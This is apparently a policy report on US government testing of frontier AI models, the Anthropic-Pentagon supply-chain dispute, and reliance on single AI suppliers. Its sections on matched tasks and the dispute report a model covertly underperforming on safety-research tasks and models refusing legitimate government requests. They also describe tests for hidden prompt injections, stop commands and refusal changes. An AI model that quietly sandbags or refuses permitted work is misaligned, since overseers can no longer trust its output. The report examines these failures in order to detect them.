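The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, was already testing unreleased models when 2026 began. Its predecessor had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The new agreements also cover tests after release and let developers supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national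 security testing*.

The White House wanted something broader because in April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. One early plan would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The order Trump eventually signed contains no such requirement.

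In late May the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, and Trump told reporters that he "didn't like aspects" of the order. Accounts of that draft conflict. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprinted New York Times story, describes a draft that required companies to submit models. It reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped persuade him that a 90-day review would help Chinese competitors. But Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) had described a voluntary scheme in which the NSA might handle classified tests. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the shelved draft nearly identical to the final order. The main change may have been the length of the review.

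Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to use it early.

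Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners, which can be earlier than its public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. Press accounts often describe the access as lasting up to 30 days before public release instead.

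On 4 August officials previewed the framework to executives from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. They told developers that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Reviewing models for biological weapons risks goes beyond the order, whose benchmark covers only hacking. Outsiders cannot tell how the framework handles this difference, because the White House kept it secret. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner (2026) reported the same in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. Conner adds that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

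The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but its justification for keeping the procedure secret is poor. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this distinction to Mitchell, and some of the executives at the meeting felt they had received little guidance. Developers cannot plan releases around a threshold they have never seen. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a sensible compromise: officials would keep the tests classified but publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review, as they already do for chip exports. They would need to revise that level often, since developers keep getting more capability out of the same computing power.

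The framework also leaves out open-weight models, though Mitchell reports that officials may add them later. The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because the case for testing before release is stronger for open models. A company can fix or withdraw a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even if it covered open models, a voluntary American scheme would do little about Chinese developers, who are unlikely to send the NSA their models before release. The government can download those models on release day, but it would have no advance warning.

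### What is voluntary and what is required

| Step | Who has to act | Can a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark | NSA, CISA and the Treasury | It has no say |
| Designate a model as covered | NSA's director | No |
| Give access for up to 30 days | Nobody | Yes |
| Wait for approval before release | Nobody, under the order | Yes, on paper |
| Set test standards for public models hosted on classified systems | The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer | It has no say |

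The last duty comes from Congress, in the 2026 defence authorisation act, as summarised in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

A company cannot opt out of the NSA's designation and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). This matters less before a model's release than after it, because the NSA can hardly score an unreleased model that it has no way to run. A developer that declines to give access therefore probably avoids the label until the model goes on sale.

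It is less certain that a company can safely decline. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from this sequence that the programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but its inference is reasonable. OpenAI may have agreed with the request on its merits, but it had also just seen what could happen to a company the government distrusted.

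*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) goes further and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It names neither the models nor its sources. If the report is right, officials are exercising a power that the order explicitly says it does not create. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one imposed without it. To get that protection, however, a company would have to be willing to sue the government, which is a large customer.

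The administration defends the voluntary approach by arguing that regulations would quickly go out of date. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished writing it. His objection applies to a law that specifies the tests, but a law could instead require access and let the NSA choose the tests, which it could change every week. Bill text that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July includes a section on enabling tests before public release.

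CAISI's role shrank as the NSA's grew. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He noted that CAISI's public reports had warned developers and businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wanted the two agencies to work together, with CAISI publishing what it could. Hospitals and other organizations choosing a model cannot read NSA reports, even though those reports might be better informed.

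The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, but he did not say whether any developer had yet given it an unreleased one. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean just an account on a company's service.

The cost of the NSA's work is also uncertain. The executive order sets no budget, and the $9 billion the White House approved for the spy agencies' chips was for using models as well as testing them.

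### The warning of December 2026

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are an example of what pre-release testing can miss. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

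According to VandeHei, the administration then asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed this account on 8 December. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The request has therefore been reported by one outlet, and the NSA has disputed that report without clearly denying it.

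The executive order would not have guaranteed the government any warning, because its 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and a company can use a model internally for months before planning one. A benchmark might also have missed the problem, because benchmarks use questions with known answers and these discoveries were new mathematics. Someone at each company had to recognise that a result was dangerous and decide to report it.

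Once the government knew, it was able to respond. The NSA employs many expert code-breakers who could judge the claims, and it issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. But on this evidence, it applied that expertise only after a phone call that no published rule required. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said in June that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about the weaponisation potential of their models (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). These companies were, but the next one might not notice what it has found, or might want to patent it.

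An easy improvement would be to require the call in the access agreements. Each company could agree to report certain discoveries to a named official with the right clearance within, say, three days, regardless of its release plans. These might include attacks on widely used encryption and new routes to a biological weapon. In return, the companies would want a promise that the NSA will not secretly keep a weakness for its own spying, since the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. The government would still depend on what the companies notice, so it should also run its own searches, as the Los Alamos scientists proposed.

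### Testing a model for the government's own use

An agency should base its test of a model's fitness on the work the model will do. It can collect a few hundred finished tasks from the unit that will use the model and have experienced staff write down what a good answer contains. Some questions should have no answer in the files. Suppose 20 out of 100 questions are like this. A model that answers the other 80 correctly but invents answers to these 20 scores 80%. A more cautious model that answers 70 correctly and reports that the files don't answer these 20 scores 90%, and is the safer choice for an analyst. A test with only answerable questions would rank the first model higher.

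The test questions must be new to the model. If a model scores 90% on published questions and 70% on freshly written ones of the same difficulty, much of the gap is probably due to memorization. The agency should keep most of its questions off any system where the supplier can record them. It should also replace some of them every few months, because even secret questions lose value as staff repeatedly paste them into chat windows.

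Testers should then attack the system. The text from Warner's office gives a useful list of methods, including poisoned training data, inputs crafted to fool the model, theft of the model, and tricks that get around its safeguards. The test should cover the whole system, because an agent with access to files can do harm that the model alone can't. Testers should also convert failure rates into expected failures per day, because even a low rate can mean daily failures. Suppose an agency gives a model 10,000 documents a day, and one in 100 contains a hidden hostile instruction. A model that follows only 2% of those instructions will still obey about two a day.

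The agency has to repeat its tests after each update, including updates to filters and surrounding software. An average score can hide large changes in which tasks the model gets right. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right and the new one gets 910. The new version may have fixed 60 old failures and introduced 50 new ones, and if all 50 involve reading Korean shipping records, the Korea desk has a much worse tool. The gain of ten could also be luck, since 110 coin tosses would often split at least as unevenly as 60 to 50. Testers should therefore read the tasks whose results changed and rerun them several times.

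Testing must be automated if the department is to deploy new models quickly. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. ChatGPT took months to reach the Pentagon's portal. In four days, software can run and score thousands of tasks, but a panel of busy officers doesn't have time to read the answers, so the agency has to prepare the questions, scoring rules and pass marks before the model arrives.

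### Matched tasks

An ordinary fitness test can fail to detect that a model performs worse when told what the work is for. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose the drop.

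A defence agency has good reason to look for the same pattern, because it could mistake a model's quietly worse work for a sign that the problem is hard, and spend months on it before suspecting the model. When a model refuses openly, the user can complain or try another one.

Testers can check whether a model performs differently depending on a task's stated purpose by giving it pairs of tasks that are otherwise identical. For example, they could ask it to speed up the same route-planning program for an ambulance service and for a missile unit. The files, tools, time limit and scoring should be the same, and the scorers should not know which version they are marking. The agency should include its actual purposes, such as surveillance, targeting and testing other AI systems. It should change only one sentence at a time so that it knows what caused any difference.

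Testers will need many pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 16% to 10%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 490 independent attempts at each version. Easier tasks help, because a model that nearly always fails has little room to do worse. Testers also could not tell from a gap alone what caused it. The model might be carrying over ethical objections from its training, or the word "missile" might lead it to write more cautious code. In either case, the agency would know which jobs to give to another model until the supplier found the cause.

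### The test range and standard methods

The White House ordered standard methods in NSPM-11, which could make such tests comparable between agencies. The methods and the plan for a test range were due by early October, but neither appears to be public. The agencies may still have met the deadlines, because the White House did not require them to publish anything.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen sets out the standard that tests must measure systems against. A system must perform as required, hold up in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent, and remain controllable when it drifts. Weapons tests already cover the first two requirements, but the other two need new measurements, some of which could be simple. Testers could change an agent's instructions halfway through a task and check whether it follows the new ones, or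 order it to stop at a random moment and count how many more actions it takes.

A cyber range would be the natural place for this testing. Testers could build copies of military networks, run agents against them, and wipe the machines afterwards, which would also reduce the chance of another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The range's value will depend on how well it is isolated and whether it has enough accelerators. Agencies should also be able to bring their own tasks. If each has to wait six months for a slot, they will go back to testing on whatever machine is free.

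### Who should do the testing

The agency that will use a model has the strongest claim to test it, because its staff know the mission, are cleared to see the classified data, and will suffer if the model fails. But they also want the model and are often under orders to adopt it quickly. An official who has promised a launch date may be too willing to pass a model with borderline results.

The NSA's position is more awkward, because it sets the threshold for covered models and decides which ones cross it, while also using Mythos experimentally, including to look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider has both the expertise and the position to catch the NSA's mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,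 as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and take no money from the developers. But several depend on Pentagon contracts, so they would be more independent of developers such as OpenAI than of the agencies whose work they checked.

A civilian body like CAISI is further removed from the agencies that use the models, and it can compare models for the whole government. It would need clearances and secret test tasks from the agencies to judge whether a model is fit for intelligence work. The reported order to stop publishing suggests that its independence is also limited.

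The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply independent methods. The same division would work for government users. An agency could write and run the full suite, and an outside team could check the method and rerun a sample the agency did not choose. If the agency reported 95% on 5,000 tasks and the outside team found 88% on a random 500, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The rerun might add a day or two, which is acceptable for most updates. For an urgent security fix, the agency could install the update before the outside team checks it.

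## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026 over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models. Within days, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, a leading US developer, a risk to its supply chain. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

Claude became available on classified networks in 2024 under a usage policy for defence customers. By January 2026, this policy allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It never allowed lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision, or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not seen these limits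 as a security risk. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and the July 2025 contract while both limits were in force.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. During these talks, Secretary Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include any-lawful-use language, which probably left Michael little room to compromise.

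Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he would not let a supplier hold a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

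Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, his order barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements for a firm that sells boots to the Army.

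The formal reasoning came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei an email about the latest draft contract that said "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

### Two laws and two courts

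Hegseth had acted under two laws. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service compromised classified military networks with malware on a USB drive. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to it. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington. A separate Lawfare analysis found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law.

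| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Contracts at stake | The Pentagon's | Potentially the whole government's |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's speech | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
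| Fair process | Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to object |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, before her final ruling in August. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that officials had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and nothing in the record shows that Hegseth considered any. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

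The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

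Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the appeals court's September ruling, No. 26-1049, for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 law, whether the department or its contractors used it. In his view, the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

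Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but this must be an error for "did not", because the majority's position was that it did. At the hearing in May, she said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of maliciousness (Law & Crime). She also called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

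The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. One refers to an "adversary", which suggests an enemy, while the other refers to "any person", which can include a supplier with honest motives. But the courts also disagreed about speech and fair process, where the facts largely overlapped. On process, Lin looked for a hearing before the ban, whereas the D.C. Circuit presumably gave weight to Anthropic's ability to request reconsideration afterwards. The Pentagon decided that request by early June.

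In practice, the military is not allowed to use Claude, and neither are contractors in their work for the military. Civilian agencies can use it, and defence contractors can use it for other business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

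In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic’s case, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the petition for rehearing was still pending in mid-November.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument starts from the democratic case for an any-lawful-use term, which is that only people who answer to the public should decide how the armed forces fight. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over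 lawful operations".

Michael stated that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the limits. A commander might worry that if hundreds of drones attacked a base at once, and software was needed to pick targets faster than people can, the attack could be over before anyone at Anthropic answered the call. Anthropic was offering flexibility, since without an exception the answer would have been no. But a commander has reason to hear the offer as a requirement to ask permission. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

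The government had much less success in court with its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Michael warned in his memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". Anthropic has no such access, and the government offered no evidence otherwise.

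The government's lawyers were left with the theory that Anthropic might poison a new version of Claude before delivering it. Any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the company could be trusted.

There is little evidence to justify the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. In a conversation with a software supplier, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but the record does not show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The Pentagon was also auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but never told the court that it had found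 any.

A better argument concerns refusals, because it doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic acting in bad faith. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. For a soldier in battle, a model's refusal of a legitimate request has the same effect whether it results from sabotage or excessive caution.

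However, government lawyers in California repeatedly cited the example of the CDC's trouble with the commercial version of Claude. The Pentagon used different models, called Claude Gov. Other companies' models also refuse requests, and OpenAI found in November that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research. Excluding one supplier therefore removes only part of the danger. Realistic tests before installation would help with every supplier's models.

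### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a practical reason for its limit on autonomous weapons: Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job. If a system chose 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the pace at which the Iran war began, and was right 99% of the time, it would still pick ten wrong targets. Without a human decision before each strike, nobody could catch those errors.

The record supports the general worry better than the specific claim. Language models can behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The Air Force colonel who ran the DASH 3 planning trial did not consider any of the tools tested ready for operational use. But Amodei's emails, as Judge Lin describes them, mention training and testing but give no error rate.

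Unreliability is also a reason to test a model, and the results can change with the next version. The contract could have tied the limit to an error rate measured by the Pentagon's own testers. The Pentagon could then have lifted the limit by showing that the error rate was low enough, without asking Anthropic for an exception.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law does not address. The purchased location data described earlier is the clearest example. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

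The Pentagon's conduct gives this argument some support. Three days after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI published its stricter surveillance terms for the Pentagon. If the Pentagon could work under those terms, it could have accepted the substance of Anthropic's surveillance limit. But OpenAI had also agreed to "all lawful purposes", and this principle may have mattered more to Hegseth than any single restriction.

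Anthropic's third argument is that the designation was a punishment. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The first talk of a supply chain risk came after the dispute had become public. Government lawyers later cited a leaked staff memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but the press report of it is dated 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination.

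Some evidence also supports the other side. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing a contract, and Hegseth offered on 24 February to drop the matter if Anthropic accepted one term. Anthropic's refusal was probably enough to end the relationship, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop private companies from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. On that point, Judge Lin's explanation is more convincing than that of the government, which stopped defending the order.

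The threats and offers are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and his order required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. A cautious buyer might keep a supplier it distrusts because losing it overnight would be worse. But a buyer who expected the supplier to sabotage its next model would not try to force it to deliver one.

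The Pentagon also had milder options. It could have ended the contract and, as Lawfare suggests, told the main contractors on specific projects not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that ordinary procurement rules would not adequately address the risk from subcontractors. This difficulty is real because Claude was built into other companies' products, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it.

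### Removing Claude

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline passed at the start of September. By 10 September, about 90% of classified work, including all of Maven, had moved to other models, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon missed its deadline by a few weeks at best, although it was fighting a war for part of that time and Judge Lin's order had suspended one of the two designations.

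The 90% figure measures progress, not the work required. Engineers may be able to connect a different model to a platform such as Palantir's quickly, but someone still has to rewrite the prompts, rerun the tests and retrain the users. If a command has 200 workflows and each takes two people three days to adapt and check, the switch takes 1,200 person-days, or about five years of work for one person.

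The dispute also harmed contractors. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and workflows "thrown into disarray", and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

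Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it to express doubts. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring, but the California court had suspended most of the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of the effect they would have had.

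Vincent reports that Michael thought the move had "been great". Maven users' preference for ChatGPT and Grok is only weak evidence for this view, because the Pentagon presumably stopped installing new versions of Claude in March. The users would then have been comparing rivals' newer models with a version of Claude that was at least several months old.

Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of" the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. The removal supports his view, since a department with a second model already running could have moved its work much faster.

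### The agency that kept Mythos

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it gained access to Mythos, a new Anthropic model, after the designation. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with White House officials. The NSA and NASA began deploying the model around that time, according to press reports that the court cites. The White House later let the NSA keep using it, partly to get around the chip shortage.

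This exception weakens the claim that Anthropic is a danger to government systems. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it is well placed to judge whether a supplier might sabotage it, and it decided that Mythos was worth having. Officials might reply that the NSA can isolate and watch a model more closely than an ordinary command can, which is true but supports putting safeguards around the model rather than banning the company.

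The exception is weaker evidence on whether the Pentagon needs an any-lawful-use term, because Judge Lin's order does not give the terms of the NSA's access. If those terms include Anthropic's two limits, the government accepted, for one agency, limits that Hegseth said no supplier could impose. If they allow every lawful use, Anthropic gave up limits that it had called essential to its purpose.

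The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. This work does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic's defence policy already allowed offensive cyber operations in January. An agency can evidently do valuable work without breaching either limit. The surveillance limit would matter more if the NSA used Mythos to search intercepted messages, some of which come from Americans. Both sides would then have to agree on how much incidental collection counts as mass surveillance. An any-lawful-use term leaves such questions to government lawyers.

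### Enforcing a no-disable rule

Three months after the designation, the White House tried to address the danger Michael had described. Under NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum, a supplier needs the government's approval to disable, degrade or materially change a system that missions depend on. Such memoranda give orders to agencies, so the rule binds a company only when an agency writes it into a contract.

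On an air-gapped network, the agency can enforce most of the rule itself. Officials can refuse any new file at the controlled transfer, and they can detect any change to the weights by checking the weights' digital fingerprint each time the system starts.

Two weak points remain. The software that runs the model may need a licence, and if it expires, the system can stop without anyone at the company touching it. Engineers can test for this by setting the clock on a spare machine forward a year. The supplier's cleared support staff may also have administrator accounts, so the agency should require one of its officials to approve each change they make.

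A supplier that runs a model in its own cloud can change the service without sending anything to the agency. It can replace the weights, tighten a filter, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany every prompt, or slow the answers by assigning fewer accelerators. The contract can name a fixed version and forbid such changes, but the agency has to notice a change before it can enforce those terms.

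An agency could detect changes to the model by sending it the same 100 questions every day and counting the refusals. Suppose the model normally refuses 2% of them, and a new filter raises the rate to 10%. If the agency investigates whenever it counts at least six refusals, it has a 94% chance of catching the change on the first day and will get a false alarm about once every two months. The agency should mix the questions with ordinary traffic so that nobody at the company can recognise them and exempt them from the filter.

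This test can detect a breach but cannot reverse it. The agency can then withhold payment or go to court, but the operation may be over by then. In a classified cloud, the model's developer may have no access while the cloud provider has extensive access, so the agency needs the same promise from both. It should also approve some urgent security fixes in advance, or the rule will leave known vulnerabilities open while officials process the paperwork.

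The rule does not cover refusals a model learned in training. If Claude or ChatGPT declines to plan a strike because of its training, the system is working as delivered, and nobody has disabled or changed it. The agency has to catch such refusals in its tests before accepting the model.

The rule also doesn't stop a supplier from withdrawing slowly by delivering no new versions. The government could try to compel the supplier under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened. It can obtain a copy of a finished model fairly easily by order, but an order is a poor way to get good research from people who don't want to do it.

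The rule also applies only to suppliers. In 2026 the military lost access to Claude because the president and the secretary ordered its removal, and Anthropic had offered to help with an orderly transition. An officer who depends on a model needs as much protection from a sudden decision by the government as from one by the supplier.

### Who may set the limits

In his assessment of NSPM-11, the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen asks who may set the limits on military AI: the firm, the executive branch, the courts or Congress.

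A firm knows its model best and can refuse to sell it for a use that it thinks will fail. But nobody elected its executives, and its refusal may not prevent that use, because the customer can find another supplier. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the same day that Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired.

The executive branch commands the armed forces and can act quickly. But under a contract term that allows any lawful use of a model, the office that wants to use it for surveillance and the lawyers who decide whether that surveillance is legal both belong to the executive branch.

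Neither court decided whether Claude may choose a human target or search Americans' location records, because courts rule only on the questions a case presents. Judge Lin ruled on free speech, due process and the limits of § 3252, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether Hegseth could exclude a supplier. If the full D.C. Circuit reverses the panel's decision, Anthropic will regain the right to compete for Pentagon work, but the Pentagon will still be free to insist on using Claude for any lawful purpose.

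Congress is the best of the four to set the two limits that Anthropic wanted, because they concern the rights of citizens and the use of lethal force more than the features of one product. It is also the slowest, and its members may know little about how the models work. Congress could forbid agencies from running AI searches on purchased data about Americans without a warrant, and set the conditions under which a weapon may select a person as a target. These laws would apply to Claude, ChatGPT and an open-weight model on the Pentagon's own machines. "Any lawful use" would then permit less, and a supplier could accept the term without having to trust the government's lawyers.

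## Ways to depend less on one supplier

An agency can lose a model its staff rely on, no matter who sets the limits on military AI. The Pentagon lost Claude in a dispute over contract terms, but a supplier can also fail for commercial or technical reasons, and a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

### How a supplier can fail

| Failure | What the agency loses | What helps most |
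|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Permission for one use, or the whole contract | A supplier with different terms, or an open-weight model |
| Bankruptcy or sale | Support and updates, perhaps the service itself | Weights in escrow or on government hardware |
| Falling behind rivals | Its edge over an opponent, though the model still works | Software that can switch models quickly |
| Outage | Service for hours or days | A model running in a different data centre |
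| Compromise | Confidence in the model or its updates | Another developer's model, or an older copy that passed its tests |
| Capacity going to other customers | Speed, or access at busy times | Reserved chips, or an order with legal priority |

The government can also respond to a company's refusal of some uses by ending its own access to that company's models. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz. An analyst could therefore lose a model that works well for her because its developer objected to something another office wanted to do.

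Falling behind is the easiest failure to miss, because nothing breaks. The agency notices only if it regularly tests its model against newer ones.

### Several suppliers

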